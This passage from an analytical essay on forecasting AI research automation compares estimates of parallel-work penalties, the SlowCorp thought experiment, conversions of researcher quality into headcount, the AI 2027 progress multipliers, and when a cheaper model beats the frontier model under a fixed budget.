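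| Basis for the exchange rate | Faster copies are worth it if λ is below |
|---|---|
| 2027 hardware curve, wider groups only | 1 |
| Steinhardt's rule | 0.67 |
| Price of fast mode, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.57 |
| 2027 hardware curve, end to end | 0.56 |
| GLM 5.3 on GB200 racks | 0.45 |
| GPU curve from 25 to 260 tokens per second | 0.41 |
| Price of fast mode, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 |

Extra speed is not worth buying at any measured rate or price in the table if λ is 0.6, as Davidson and Houlden have it, but it is worth buying at all of them if λ is 0.3. The choice therefore depends on λ, which forecasters have mostly had to guess.

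### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

One way to estimate the value of faster researchers without choosing an exponent is to imagine slowing researchers down instead. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary companies that use the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work on AI research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
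| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after automation, with 200,000 AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. The factor of 50 includes thinking speed, a factor of about three for working around the clock, and some allowance for better coordination.

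SlowCorp reverses the change from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, which makes the effect of that change easier to judge. SlowCorp's staff have a week to use a year's worth of compute. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in at most about a tenth of a year. They argue that if losing speed, headcount and quality slows progress at least tenfold, a similar gain should speed it up at least tenfold. Their best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speedup of around 20 times.

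The comparison allows for losses from working in parallel, which grow with headcount. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. Greenblatt and Lifland describe the allowance as roughly equivalent to λ = 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers and λ = 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. With those exponents, the two changes in headcount are worth about the same: a factor of 3.1 for the fivefold change and 3.2 for the fiftyfold one.

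We can check the guess against Davidson and Houlden's formula. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.3, AutomatedCorp's headcount and speed alone would raise the pace 12.7-fold, so its better researchers would have to raise it about another 1.6-fold to reach 20. With λ = 0.6, headcount and speed alone would raise it 23-fold. The two approaches agree fairly well, but a person's intuition about SlowCorp may draw on the same beliefs about bottlenecks that led Davidson and Houlden to choose α = 0.5, so the agreement only weakly confirms the guess.

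#### Is the mirror image fair?

The argument assumes that gains and losses are symmetric, and Greenblatt and Lifland list several reasons why they might not be. People need time to get started and switch between tasks, which takes up much of a week, so SlowCorp may achieve less than a fiftieth of what it would in a year. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp mostly gains more people of a calibre that NormalCorp already has in small numbers. If a few exceptional people drive most progress, losing them would slow SlowCorp more than the additional researchers would speed up AutomatedCorp.

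A company might also have roughly the right mix of staff and chips already. A farm with a fixed area of land would lose most of its wheat with a hundredth of the water, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's AI companies have this balance, because the compute used for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and companies cannot simply hire much faster staff.

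Their main defence of symmetry is a thought experiment about aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. To these aliens, a company like NormalCorp would look like full automation. They could use the same arguments to claim that faster researchers would hardly help, and they would be wrong. Anyone who expects returns to run out just above the human level therefore needs a specific reason, such as an experiment or a detailed account of how AI research works.

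One such reason, according to a commenter, is that today's AI companies use methods suited to today's ratio of people to chips. Those methods would not fit SlowCorp, which would have 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time to complete a normal training run. SlowCorp would do badly partly because of this mismatch and partly because it has less labour, and only the shortage of labour is reversed in AutomatedCorp. A fairer comparison would use a SlowCorp whose whole field had developed under these limits, with more automated parameter searches and training runs spread over more chips. The commenter expected that company to be slower than today's, but could not say by how much. This seems to us the most damaging objection, because the argument gets much of its force from the picture of a helpless SlowCorp, which the objection removes.

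Another commenter pointed out that fifty million chips for a short period cannot do everything that fewer chips can do over many years, since developers can't make a training run ten times faster by using ten times as many chips. The post asks readers to ignore this and to imagine, if it helps, that SlowCorp's chips are 50 times as fast. The commenter accepted the correction but still found it hard to set the intuition aside.

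Another comment was that progress depends on the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, which has not grown with total compute. The reply was that a company could aim for smaller models and run more experiments close to that size. It included an estimate that training with a thousandth of the compute would give up a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which a much faster company might soon recover. The commenter found this plausible.

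#### How much of the gain comes from headcount

A commenter who leaned towards a speedup of 10 instead of 20 argued that a thousand research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that managing them could become disproportionately hard. The reply conceded that losses from working in parallel might be severe, but pointed out that AutomatedCorp's researchers would also be faster. Even at λ = 0.4, 50 times the headcount would be worth as much as a fivefold gain in speed, on top of each researcher's own 50-fold gain. Because part of the increase in labour comes from speed, doubts about the value of extra headcount weaken the case for a large speedup less than they would if it all came from extra copies.

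The reply described 0.4 as about the harshest penalty its author had heard of, and attributed it from memory to software engineering studies. But the post assumes 0.3 for the larger jump, and some estimates from economics are even lower.

Doubts about speed matter more. One commenter pictured automation as adding more people who can also think for longer between experiments, and tentatively expected poor returns to the longer thinking. In this view, researchers learn which experiments are worth running mainly by seeing results, so a fast researcher soon runs out of useful things to think about. If so, speed should have its own exponent below 1, and having faster copies would be less of an advantage over having more of them.

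Another participant suggested modelling research as a tree of discoveries, each of which depends on earlier ones. Extra workers mostly wait in a deep, narrow tree, but in a wide one they can find ways around a slow step. The person who replied doubted that toy models would add much to what we can learn from how AI companies divide their work today and from what economists usually find.

### Estimates from economics

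Economists call the parallel loss the "stepping on toes" effect. A meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020), *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, found an average exponent of around 0.2. At that value, a researcher who thinks twice as fast would be worth 32 ordinary ones. The estimates vary widely, show signs of publication bias, and tend to be higher when economists measure research resources by labour, the measure closest to headcount. Some of the samples cover whole countries, where rival organisations duplicate one another's work in secret. A single developer that controls all its researchers could avoid some of that duplication.

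Forecasters have generally chosen higher values. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use λ = 3/4 in an equation for the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = constant × researchers^λ × technology^(−β)

This equation shows why λ is hard to estimate from history. If the number of researchers and the level of technology both grow at steady rates, technology's growth rate equals λ/β times that of the researchers. Historical trends therefore reveal the ratio of λ to β but not λ itself. A world with small parallel losses where ideas quickly become harder to find can produce the same trend as a world with large losses where this happens slowly. A sudden 30-fold increase in headcount would have very different effects in the two worlds.

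Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for their λ value of 0.6. They vary the product λα between 0.15 and 0.6 rather than giving λ its own range. If the labour share α is 0.5, the bottom of that range corresponds to λ = 0.3 and the top to λ = 1.2. A λ of 1.2 would mean that two researchers achieve more than twice as much as one, so the upper part of the range requires a larger labour share.

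### A limit that moves with technology

A constant λ also implies that enough copies could achieve any pace of progress. Trammell considers this implausible and proposes that research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing and recombining their work. His example of such "parallelization technology" is Anthropic's system for running teams of agents. Under his proposal, a developer could productively use only a limited amount of research effort at any given time, and better tools would raise that limit.

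The speed of the feedback loop would then depend on how fast the limit rises. If the limit keeps up with the growing population of AI researchers, the usual models hold. If it rises more slowly than the population but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation could raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Trammell does not claim to know which case applies, and says researchers have barely studied the parameter that determines this.

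Automation could raise the limit considerably at the start. New copies can load the same context as existing ones and exchange code and experiment logs directly. But identical copies tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He regards the copies' present lack of diversity as a severe limitation, but expects developers to make them more varied through fine-tuning and continual learning.

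### Experiments with AI agents

Experiments with research agents can now measure parallel losses directly. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents improve the programs that control real robots. Each agent had its own robot, and the agents copied successful methods from one another through a shared code repository. Going from one agent to eight cut the time to master a block-pushing task from roughly five hours to two. For inserting pins into small holes, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

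By our arithmetic, these results imply an exponent of about 0.4, since eight times as many agents made progress 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast. Measuring the time to a fixed target also avoids the problem with historical data, because small and large fleets face the same rise in difficulty. But the number of robots grew along with the number of agents, so 0.4 describes labour and experiments together. That fits Davidson and Houlden's main equations with λ = 0.4, but not their formula for the initial speedup, in which eight times the experimental capacity alone would raise the pace 2.8-fold. The comparison is loose, since robots are not experiment compute, but it counts against a formula that does not apply the parallel penalty to experiments.

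In the experiment's larger fleets, agents spent more of their time summarising one another's work and less running their robots. Token use per minute grew roughly in line with fleet size up to four agents but rose sharply at eight. For pin insertion, the fleet of eight therefore needed more than three times as many tokens in total as a single agent. A developer with a fixed inference budget would be doubly disadvantaged by running a large group, because each copy needs more tokens and contributes less.

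*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the choice between copies and speed because it held the total budget fixed. It compared one agent that used the whole budget in a single long session with four agents that split the budget and couldn't see one another's results. The single agent goes through four times as many steps as each of the four, so it resembles a researcher who thinks four times as fast. It should do better than the four agents if λ is below 1.

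Four parallel agents did better on three of the four tasks. They raised the average score in a programming contest by 21%, cut the running time of a piece of chip code by 14%, and scored 10% higher on another optimisation problem. They made no difference on the fourth task, which was to improve the training of a small language model and is the closest of the four to AI research. Each comparison covers only three runs per setting, all with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a relatively cheap model.

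The lone agent's memory of its own attempts held it back. As its session grew, it made smaller edits and reasoned less. On the chip-code task, two-thirds of its spending went on turns that produced no new candidate solution. When Tan and colleagues restarted a stalled agent with only its best solution so far, its score on the programming contest rose by 4.5%, compared with 1.6% if it continued, and restarting cost about half as much. Some of the benefit of using four agents may therefore come from starting fresh four times, which a single fast copy could also do. Until developers solve the memory problem, though, a model that counts a tenfold gain in speed as a tenfold gain in labour overstates what a fast copy would achieve on a long project.

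The way agents are organised also changes the returns to headcount. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) says that duplicate work wastes computation and that indiscriminate sharing can make parallel agents settle on the same approach too early. It reports that, in experiments on making chip code faster, agents that had specialised roles and shared their experience produced code with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than agents that explored independently. Agents that shared without specialised roles did worse than those with them in all seven comparisons, by up to a third. An exponent measured with one way of organising agents may not apply to another.

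The headcounts in these experiments are far below those in the forecasts. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a running population of ten thousand AI researchers, in which lead researchers compete for compute through grant proposals and independent review. One lab in the population reported a way to train language models to the same quality with about 30% less compute, but the labs that tested the result do not yet agree on it. Even if the result holds up, estimating λ would require comparing this population with a smaller one.

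Trammell proposes to measure the missing relationship by giving larger and larger populations of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and a fixed period to work on it. The results would show at what headcount extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point moves. Until someone runs such a test, the ENPIRE estimate of 0.4 is the most direct measurement available, but applying it to 30,000 copies means extrapolating from a fleet of eight.

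## How models convert researcher quality into headcount

A takeoff model that measures research labour in copies has to express a better researcher as some number of ordinary ones. It does this with a quality exchange rate, q, which is the number of headcount doublings that match the quality gain from one doubling of effective training compute. Most estimates of q lie between about 1 and 2.5. One copy of a model trained with ten times the effective compute is worth ten copies of the old model if q is 1, and more than 300 if q is 2.5.

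### Counting a better model as more copies

Davidson and Houlden measure all software progress in parallel copies, so they have to decide how many copies a more capable model is worth. If such a model helps as much as having four times as many copies would, they count it as two doublings of software.

The best historical data are on training efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to reach a given level of ability. After such a doubling, a developer can train a model with twice the effective compute on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden treat that model as worth two doublings of headcount. They base this on toy machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5, and they give the experiments more weight.

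In a footnote, they split each figure into N, the number of times the better model doubles output per operation spent running it, and a fixed 0.5. They add the 0.5 because the developer can also run that model with 1.4 times less compute, which is half a doubling. Subtracting it leaves N = 1.2 for the toy experiments, 2.0 for the human studies and 1.5 for the value they use. The footnote takes N from a separate working document and names neither the experiments nor the studies, so readers can't judge from the paper alone how closely either resembles AI research.

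The fixed 0.5 probably comes from the rule of thumb of training a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute then grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a run with twice the compute produces a model 1.4 times as large, which takes 1.4 times as much compute to run. A better training method provides the same ability without the larger size. If this reading is right, q depends on how the developer doubles its effective compute. With a fixed inference budget, a doubling from better methods is equivalent to two doublings of headcount, while a doubling from a larger training run is equivalent to only 1.5.

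The choice of q also affects how fast software already seems to be improving. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training efficiency doubles every six months, including improvements made after the main stage of training. At q = 2, software measured in copies doubles every three months. Using q = 2 also doubles their estimate of r, the returns to software research.

Multiplying q by p, the number of times the pace doubles when headcount doubles, turns it into a speedup:

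pace = (increase in effective compute)^(q × p)

At q = 2 and p = 0.3, a tenfold increase in effective compute has the same effect as running 100 times as many copies, and it multiplies the pace of progress by 10^0.6, or about 4. Estimates from the toy experiments would give a multiplier of 3.2, and those from the human studies would give 5.6.

### How many median researchers equal a top one

Differences between human researchers provide another way to estimate the value of quality. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) report a small survey of friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. They expected an answer of about 4. The median of the eight responses was 6.25.

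They also report 3.25 for research taste alone, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Their own estimate of the gain from raising a real company's staff to the level of its best person is 2.5, which is smaller because a real company already employs some excellent researchers.

We can convert these gains into headcount by asking how many times larger a company would have to be to speed up by the same factor. The answer is the gain raised to the power 1/p.

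| Comparison | Gain in pace | Equivalent headcount at p = 0.3 | Equivalent headcount at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All top against all median | 6.25× | 450× | 21× |
| The same, research taste only | 3.25× | 51× | 7× |
| All top against a real company's mix | 2.5× | 21× | 5× |

One top researcher is therefore worth about 450 median ones at p = 0.3 but only 21 at p = 0.6. The top researcher adds the same gain in both cases, but extra median researchers add less when p is low, so it takes more of them to match that gain. At p = 0.15, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, it would take about 200,000.

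At p = 0.3, the gain of 2.5 is equivalent to 21 researchers, fewer than the "much more than 30" that Davidson and Houlden expect from one top researcher. The two forecasts are compatible if p is lower than 0.3 or if the best researchers add more than Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate.

Eight answers from friends of the forecasters are weak evidence, and nobody has seen either of the companies in the question. A company made up entirely of top researchers would also contain many different people, whereas AI researchers might be copies of a single researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for this with a separate penalty for lost diversity. Their wild guess is that it would multiply the pace by between 0.28 and 0.95.

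### What a tenfold increase in effective compute buys

The survey does not cover how much effective compute it takes to turn a median researcher into a top one. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could give a developer three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and ranked 20 times higher among human professionals. Going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank. For a system that is already the best, a further tenfold improvement is as large a gain as going from 10th to 1st, or being the best engineer on ten Earths.

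Greenblatt calls this division of the gains speculative and says it may not be the best one. He includes extra copies partly because some work benefits more from parallel effort than from intelligence. A developer that wants to train several generations of models within a year would also have to shorten its training runs, which favours smaller and faster models.

He prefers a version that measures quality in standard deviations among the people in a profession, with a gain of about 1.2 for each tenfold increase in effective compute. His main evidence is that GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored about one standard deviation higher on exams taken by humans. Successive OpenAI reasoning models also gained about one standard deviation each on programming and mathematics contests. Other comparisons give higher values, with 2 to 4 for the Go program AlphaGo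 Zero and 2 to 6 for the relationship between brain size and IQ.

The same proportional gain in rank corresponds to fewer standard deviations near the top of a profession. By Greenblatt's figures for a field of two million people, moving from one to two standard deviations above the median improves a person's rank sixfold, while moving from three to four improves it 43-fold. Greenblatt thinks rank may describe progress better around the level of the best humans, but expects it to understate progress beyond them. For example, he believes the best Go program that developers could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

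#### Davidson's recheck

In an online discussion with readers, Davidson checked his assumption by combining this guess with the *AI 2027* survey. He found that a tenfold increase in effective compute would raise the pace of research 2.2-fold, rather than the fourfold his median parameters imply. By our arithmetic, the 2.2-fold figure corresponds to q = 1.14. He called the gap fairly big and said he might have given too much weight to quality.

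We can reproduce his result using Davidson and Houlden's assumption, made elsewhere, that the median technical employee at a frontier AI company ranks about 1,000th in the world. If each tenfold increase in effective compute improves rank 20-fold, going from 1,000th to 1st takes 2.3 such increases. If the full improvement is worth a factor of 6.25, each tenfold increase is worth a factor of 2.2. Greenblatt gets almost the same answer using standard deviations. He places the median employee about three standard deviations below the company's few best researchers, a gap of 2.5 tenfold increases worth a factor of 2.1 each.

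Davidson first got only 1.5 because he mistakenly used 2.5 for a real company's mix instead of 6.25, an error a reader noticed. At 1.5, q would be about 0.6, so doubling effective compute would help less than doubling the number of copies. Davidson thought that had to be wrong, and by our arithmetic the corrected figure narrowly avoids that result.

However, the recheck counts only the improvement in rank, and Greenblatt's bundle also contains extra copies and speed. Davidson acknowledged that including them would narrow the gap. The formula for the initial speedup, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, shows by how much:

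| Part of the bundle | Gain per tenfold effective compute | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 3× | 1.4× |
| Speed | 1.25× | 1.1× |
| Quality | 20-fold better rank | 2.2× |
| All three | | 3.4× |

A factor of 3.4 corresponds to q = 1.8, which is close to the result of the toy experiments and not far below the 2 that Davidson and Houlden use. So we think the recheck gives little reason to lower q, as long as q is meant to cover everything a developer gains from more effective compute. About two-thirds of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, still comes from quality. Our estimate of that part relies on eight survey answers and a guess about rank, so it could easily be wrong by enough to move q below 1.5 or above 2.

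### Can enough average researchers match a genius?

A reader of Davidson and Houlden's forecast objected to converting quality into headcount at all. The reader argued that most of the progress would come from more intelligent AI systems, and that a system that became the most intelligent being in the world would find ideas nobody before it could have found. In the reader's view, no number of average researchers would find those ideas, so it makes little sense to express the system as a large number of average researchers.

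Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average people could match a genius, but he converts quality into headcount in small steps. Suppose that someone one standard deviation above average speeds up research as much as three average people would, by a factor of 1.5. He then assumes that each further standard deviation raises the pace by another factor of 1.5, so a researcher between five and six standard deviations above average speeds up progress tenfold. We calculate that the model counts this person as about 500 average researchers, although 500 real average researchers might never achieve as much.

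His defence is that two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out. The model converts gains in quality into extra copies, and it assumes that adding copies always helps. The second assumption would be absurd for literal copies, but most of the model's "copies" are really gains in quality, so adding more should keep helping for as long as improving quality does.

At q = 2, a millionfold increase in effective compute counts as a trillionfold increase in headcount. Davidson and Houlden use Greenblatt's bundle to describe what the same increase might look like in practice, with 30,000 AI systems at 30 times human speed becoming 30 million far more capable ones at 120 times human speed. The larger number of copies accounts for a factor of only 1,000 in the trillion, and speed and quality account for the remaining factor of a billion.

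We think Davidson's defence works for a single value of p but fails when p varies. If a tenfold increase in effective compute makes research four times as fast, q has to be 2 when p is 0.3, 4 when p is 0.15, and 1 when p is 0.6. Davidson and Houlden draw p and r independently in their simulations, without adjusting q. If q stays at 2, the tenfold increase makes research 2 times as fast at the lowest p and 16 times as fast at the highest. A low p is supposed to mean that large groups work together inefficiently, but in the model it also makes better researchers less valuable.

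Trammell suggests that there is a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If so, the limit would apply to the 30 million actual copies but not to the gains in quality. A model that merges quality and headcount into a single number for labour cannot apply the limit to headcount alone.

#### Returns above the human range

Davidson's chain of equal steps also assumes that quality is worth as much above the human range as within it. The reader expected it to be worth more, since a system that surpasses everyone has a supply of undiscovered ideas to itself. Davidson suggested testing this by comparing the very best researcher with the tenth best to see whether returns rise towards the top, and guessed that they would. Greenblatt thinks returns could also fall steeply a little beyond the human range, even if nothing within that range suggests a decline.

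Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that doubling r to account for capability, as Davidson does, is too little. Researchers usually measure better algorithms downwards, by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old result. Measuring upwards, by how much more compute the old method would need to match the new result, could give a far larger number. They compare this to chess, where even billions of years of study would not make Magnus Carlsen as good as the top programs. If older methods could not achieve some abilities with any amount of compute, the upward measure has no finite value.

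But their own survey, combined with Greenblatt's bundle, supports a q of about 1.8. A much higher value therefore has to be justified by gains beyond the best human researchers, which no survey of humans can measure.

### Where AI 2027's multipliers come from

*Takeoff Forecast* relies heavily on such gains. Its speedup, the "AI R&D progress multiplier", rises from 5 to 2,000 over four milestones.

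| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human at coding for AI research | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human at all of AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence: far better than the best humans at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

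The first figure comes from a list of ways fast, cheap coding could save experiment compute, such as catching bugs before a run or concentrating chips on the most important project. Multiplying guesses for each gives a speedup of 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5.

For the superhuman AI researcher, they tried three methods and trusted the two that made progress about 25 times as fast. One of those starts with a company whose staff become 30 times faster, which they estimate would make progress 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 3, making everyone as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5, and the loss of diversity roughly halves the total. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives 5.5 for the speed and 2.8 for the headcount. The forecasts therefore nearly agree on the effects of copies and speed, and the rest of the difference comes from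 quality.

From there, quality accounts for the whole increase. The definition of a superintelligent AI researcher keeps the number of copies and their speed at the same multiples of the human workforce, but puts the system twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland value each of these two gaps at 3.25, the survey result for research taste, because they think coding skill will no longer be the main constraint at that stage. Together the two gaps multiply the pace by about 10, which takes the multiplier from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, they estimate another 1.25 jumps of that size. This would multiply the pace by about 18, but they reduce that factor to 8 because they expect returns to fall.

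In Dean's hardware forecast, the company goes from 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in the first quarter of 2027 to 600,000 at 430 in the fourth. Under the formula, doubling the copies raises the pace by a factor of 1.2 and the extra speed raises it by 1.4, for a total of 1.7. Over the same period, the multiplier rises 400-fold, so quality, including the step from a good coder to a complete researcher, must account for the remaining factor of about 240. If the first-quarter population instead grew to the larger one in Dean's summary, a million copies at 50 times human speed, copies and speed would contribute a factor of 2.4 and quality about 160.

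The rise from 25 to 2,000 equals 3.7 median-to-top gaps in taste above the best human researcher. The multipliers are also very sensitive to the value of a gap. If Kokotajlo and Lifland had used the full survey result of 6.25 instead of 3.25, the third multiplier would be nearly 1,000 instead of 250. To get an 80-fold gain from headcount alone, a company would need about two million times as many researchers at p = 0.3.

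They defend the extrapolation by pointing to the distribution of human research ability. The best researchers seem to be far ahead of very good ones, with no sign that ability levels off at the top, and it would be a coincidence if the best people alive were close to the limit of what is possible. They believe the limit of skill at choosing experiments alone is at least 1,000 times beyond the top humans, though they say this is hard to reason about. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the takeoff forecast helped place the milestones relative to one another, but mainly explained the authors' reasoning and did not feed directly into the scenario.

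### Research taste as a separate input

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has since replaced this forecast with a model that handles quality differently. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats research taste as an input of its own:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work the company gets done, depends on coding labour and experiment compute. More copies increase coding labour with a parallel exponent of about 0.5, so four times as many copies supply twice the labour. Taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. Doubling taste doubles research effort, whatever the number of copies.

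The model never calculates how many median researchers would equal a top one. Its developers regard parallel workers as a much less natural unit than taste. The model also avoids the problem with a varying p, because it applies the parallel penalty only to coding labour. A forecaster can therefore assume that large groups work badly together without making good judgement less valuable.

The model represents good judgement as a number called taste. The median researcher at the company has a taste of 1, and the top researcher, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI systems' taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows by a given factor. This rate is based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures. AI systems replace the human researchers they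 surpass, starting with the weakest, and the company's taste is the average of everyone who remains.

At Lifland's median settings in December 2025, each doubling of effective compute raised research taste by 0.248 doublings. A tenfold increase in effective compute therefore multiplied taste by 1.8, which we calculate as a gain of about 1.35 standard deviations, close to Greenblatt's 1.2. Both estimates are based on how fast AI has improved on tests with human scores, so their agreement does not show that research taste improves at the same rate.

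The next table puts the estimates on a common scale, using p = 0.3 to express the last column in headcount.

| Estimate | What it covers | Pace after tenfold effective compute | Equivalent q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, human productivity studies | All gains | 5.6× | 2.5 |
| Davidson and Houlden, value used | All gains | 4.0× | 2.0 |
| Redwood Research's bundle, with the *AI 2027* survey | All gains | 3.4× | 1.8 |
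| Davidson and Houlden, toy experiments | All gains | 3.2× | 1.7 |
| Davidson's recheck | Quality only | 2.2× | 1.1 |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, December 2025 | Research taste only | 1.8× | 0.8 |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the estimates include. The four estimates that cover all gains differ in pace by less than a factor of 2, but small differences grow when a forecast spans several tenfold increases. Over six tenfold increases, a multiplier of 4.0 per increase compounds to about 4,000, and a multiplier of 3.4 to about 1,500.

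#### When taste alone is enough

Because taste has its own growth rate, it could in principle drive an accelerating takeoff without more coders or chips. This is called a taste-only singularity, and it happens if taste grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. In Lifland's December settings, the rate for taste was 0.248 and the rate for ideas becoming harder to find was 0.315, so each doubling of the speedup would take about 20% longer than the one before. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling had taken about 30% less time than the last. Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. Even so, taste alone was enough for acceleration in 38% of the simulations.

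According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Lifland raised his taste slope, the rate at which taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3 in August 2026 because of a forthcoming evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research. He also raised the ratio between top and median taste from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo left his slope at 3 and his ratio at about 4. Brendan Halstead, contributing estimates for the first time, chose a slope of 2.69 and a ratio of 4.35.

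Scaling Lifland's December rate by these changes, with everything else held fixed, raises it from 0.248 to about 0.29. Halstead's slope and ratio would give 0.36, and Kokotajlo's would give 0.38. Although the three built the model together and saw the same evidence, Lifland's new rate is still below the threshold of 0.315 and the other two are above it. The update also accounts for the time needed to train new models, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely at any of these settings.

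#### How well the model describes taste

Averaging the taste of everyone at the company probably understates the contribution of its best people because, as one commenter pointed out, a few top researchers can set the direction for hundreds of others. Lifland's team had intended to change this but ran out of time. The commenter also questioned whether taste keeps growing exponentially far above the human range. At nine standard deviations above the median, the formula implies ideas about 50 times as good as a median researcher's. The model does cap taste, which slows growth before it gets too far.

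A survey of 12 people, again a tiny sample, slightly supports the exponential form within the human range. In the survey, a standard deviation was worth about as much between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top, which is what the formula assumes.

A different criticism is that a model's taste may change over time. Another commenter described taste as rules of thumb that researchers build up by running experiments, and that become less useful as the field moves into unfamiliar territory. On this view, a system trained on every textbook and expert interview would start with excellent taste but would need a steady supply of new results to keep it. Multiplying taste by experiment throughput would then be misleading, because a company that ran fewer experiments would also end up with worse taste.

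Direct measurements would make these arguments easier to settle. In P-Zero's preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks where evaluators can check the answer, such as judging which of several experiments will work. Choosing a research direction that proves useful a year later is harder to score, and may be where the best human researchers differ most from the median.

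## When a cheaper model beats the frontier model under a fixed budget

A cheaper model gives a developer more copies or faster copies for the same budget, but each copy is worse at research. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on the quality exchange rate q, which converts the lost quality into an equivalent number of copies, and on the parallel exponent λ, which does the same for speed.

### The break-even rule

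Suppose a model costs c times less to run than the frontier model, and its quality matches what the developer would get from d times less effective compute. One frontier copy is then worth d^q copies of the cheaper model. The budget for one frontier copy pays for c cheap ones, so the cheaper model wins as extra copies if:

c > d^q

The developer can also keep the number of copies fixed and run each one c times as fast. Since labour grows only with headcount to the power λ, one copy that is c times as fast is worth c^(1/λ) ordinary ones. The cheaper model wins as extra speed if:

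c^(1/λ) > d^q

Speed makes the condition easier to meet. At λ = 0.6, one copy running five times as fast matches about 15 copies at the original speed. A smaller model can also run faster at the same batch size, because the chips read fewer parameters on each pass.

We can't observe d directly, but we can convert it into time. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, a model that is d times behind trails by log10(d) years. The cheaper model can trail by up to 12 × log10(c) / q months and still break even if the saving buys copies, and that limit is divided by λ if the saving buys speed. The table shows our results for λ = 0.6.

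| Saving (c) | Copies, q = 2 | Speed, q = 2 | Copies, q = 1.14 | Speed, q = 1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3 months | 5 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 5× | 4 months | 7 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 10× | 6 months | 10 months | 11 months | 18 months |
| 30× | 9 months | 15 months | 16 months | 26 months |

The tenfold annual growth in effective compute assumed here may be too low, since Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency gains alone is about tenfold a year and developers also keep increasing their training compute. If effective compute grew 100-fold a year, all of these lags would halve.

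q should count only gains in quality, because c already covers the cost of running the model. The value of 1.14 comes from Davidson's recheck, which did this. Redwood Research's full bundle gave 1.8, but part of that came from running more and faster copies, so using it here would count the same saving twice. Davidson and Houlden's value of 2 seems to avoid this double counting, because it appears to leave out what each copy costs to run.

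The rule also implies that a cheaper model needs distillation or newer training methods to make it unusually good for its size. As a rule of thumb, training compute grows with the square of a model's size, so a model with a fifth of the parameters has 25 times less training compute. In general d equals c², so the smaller model wins only if q is below 0.5 when the savings go to extra copies, or below 0.83 when they go to extra speed. All the estimates of q discussed so far are above 0.5, and only the lowest, 0.8 for research taste alone, is below 0.83.

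### A fifth of the cost

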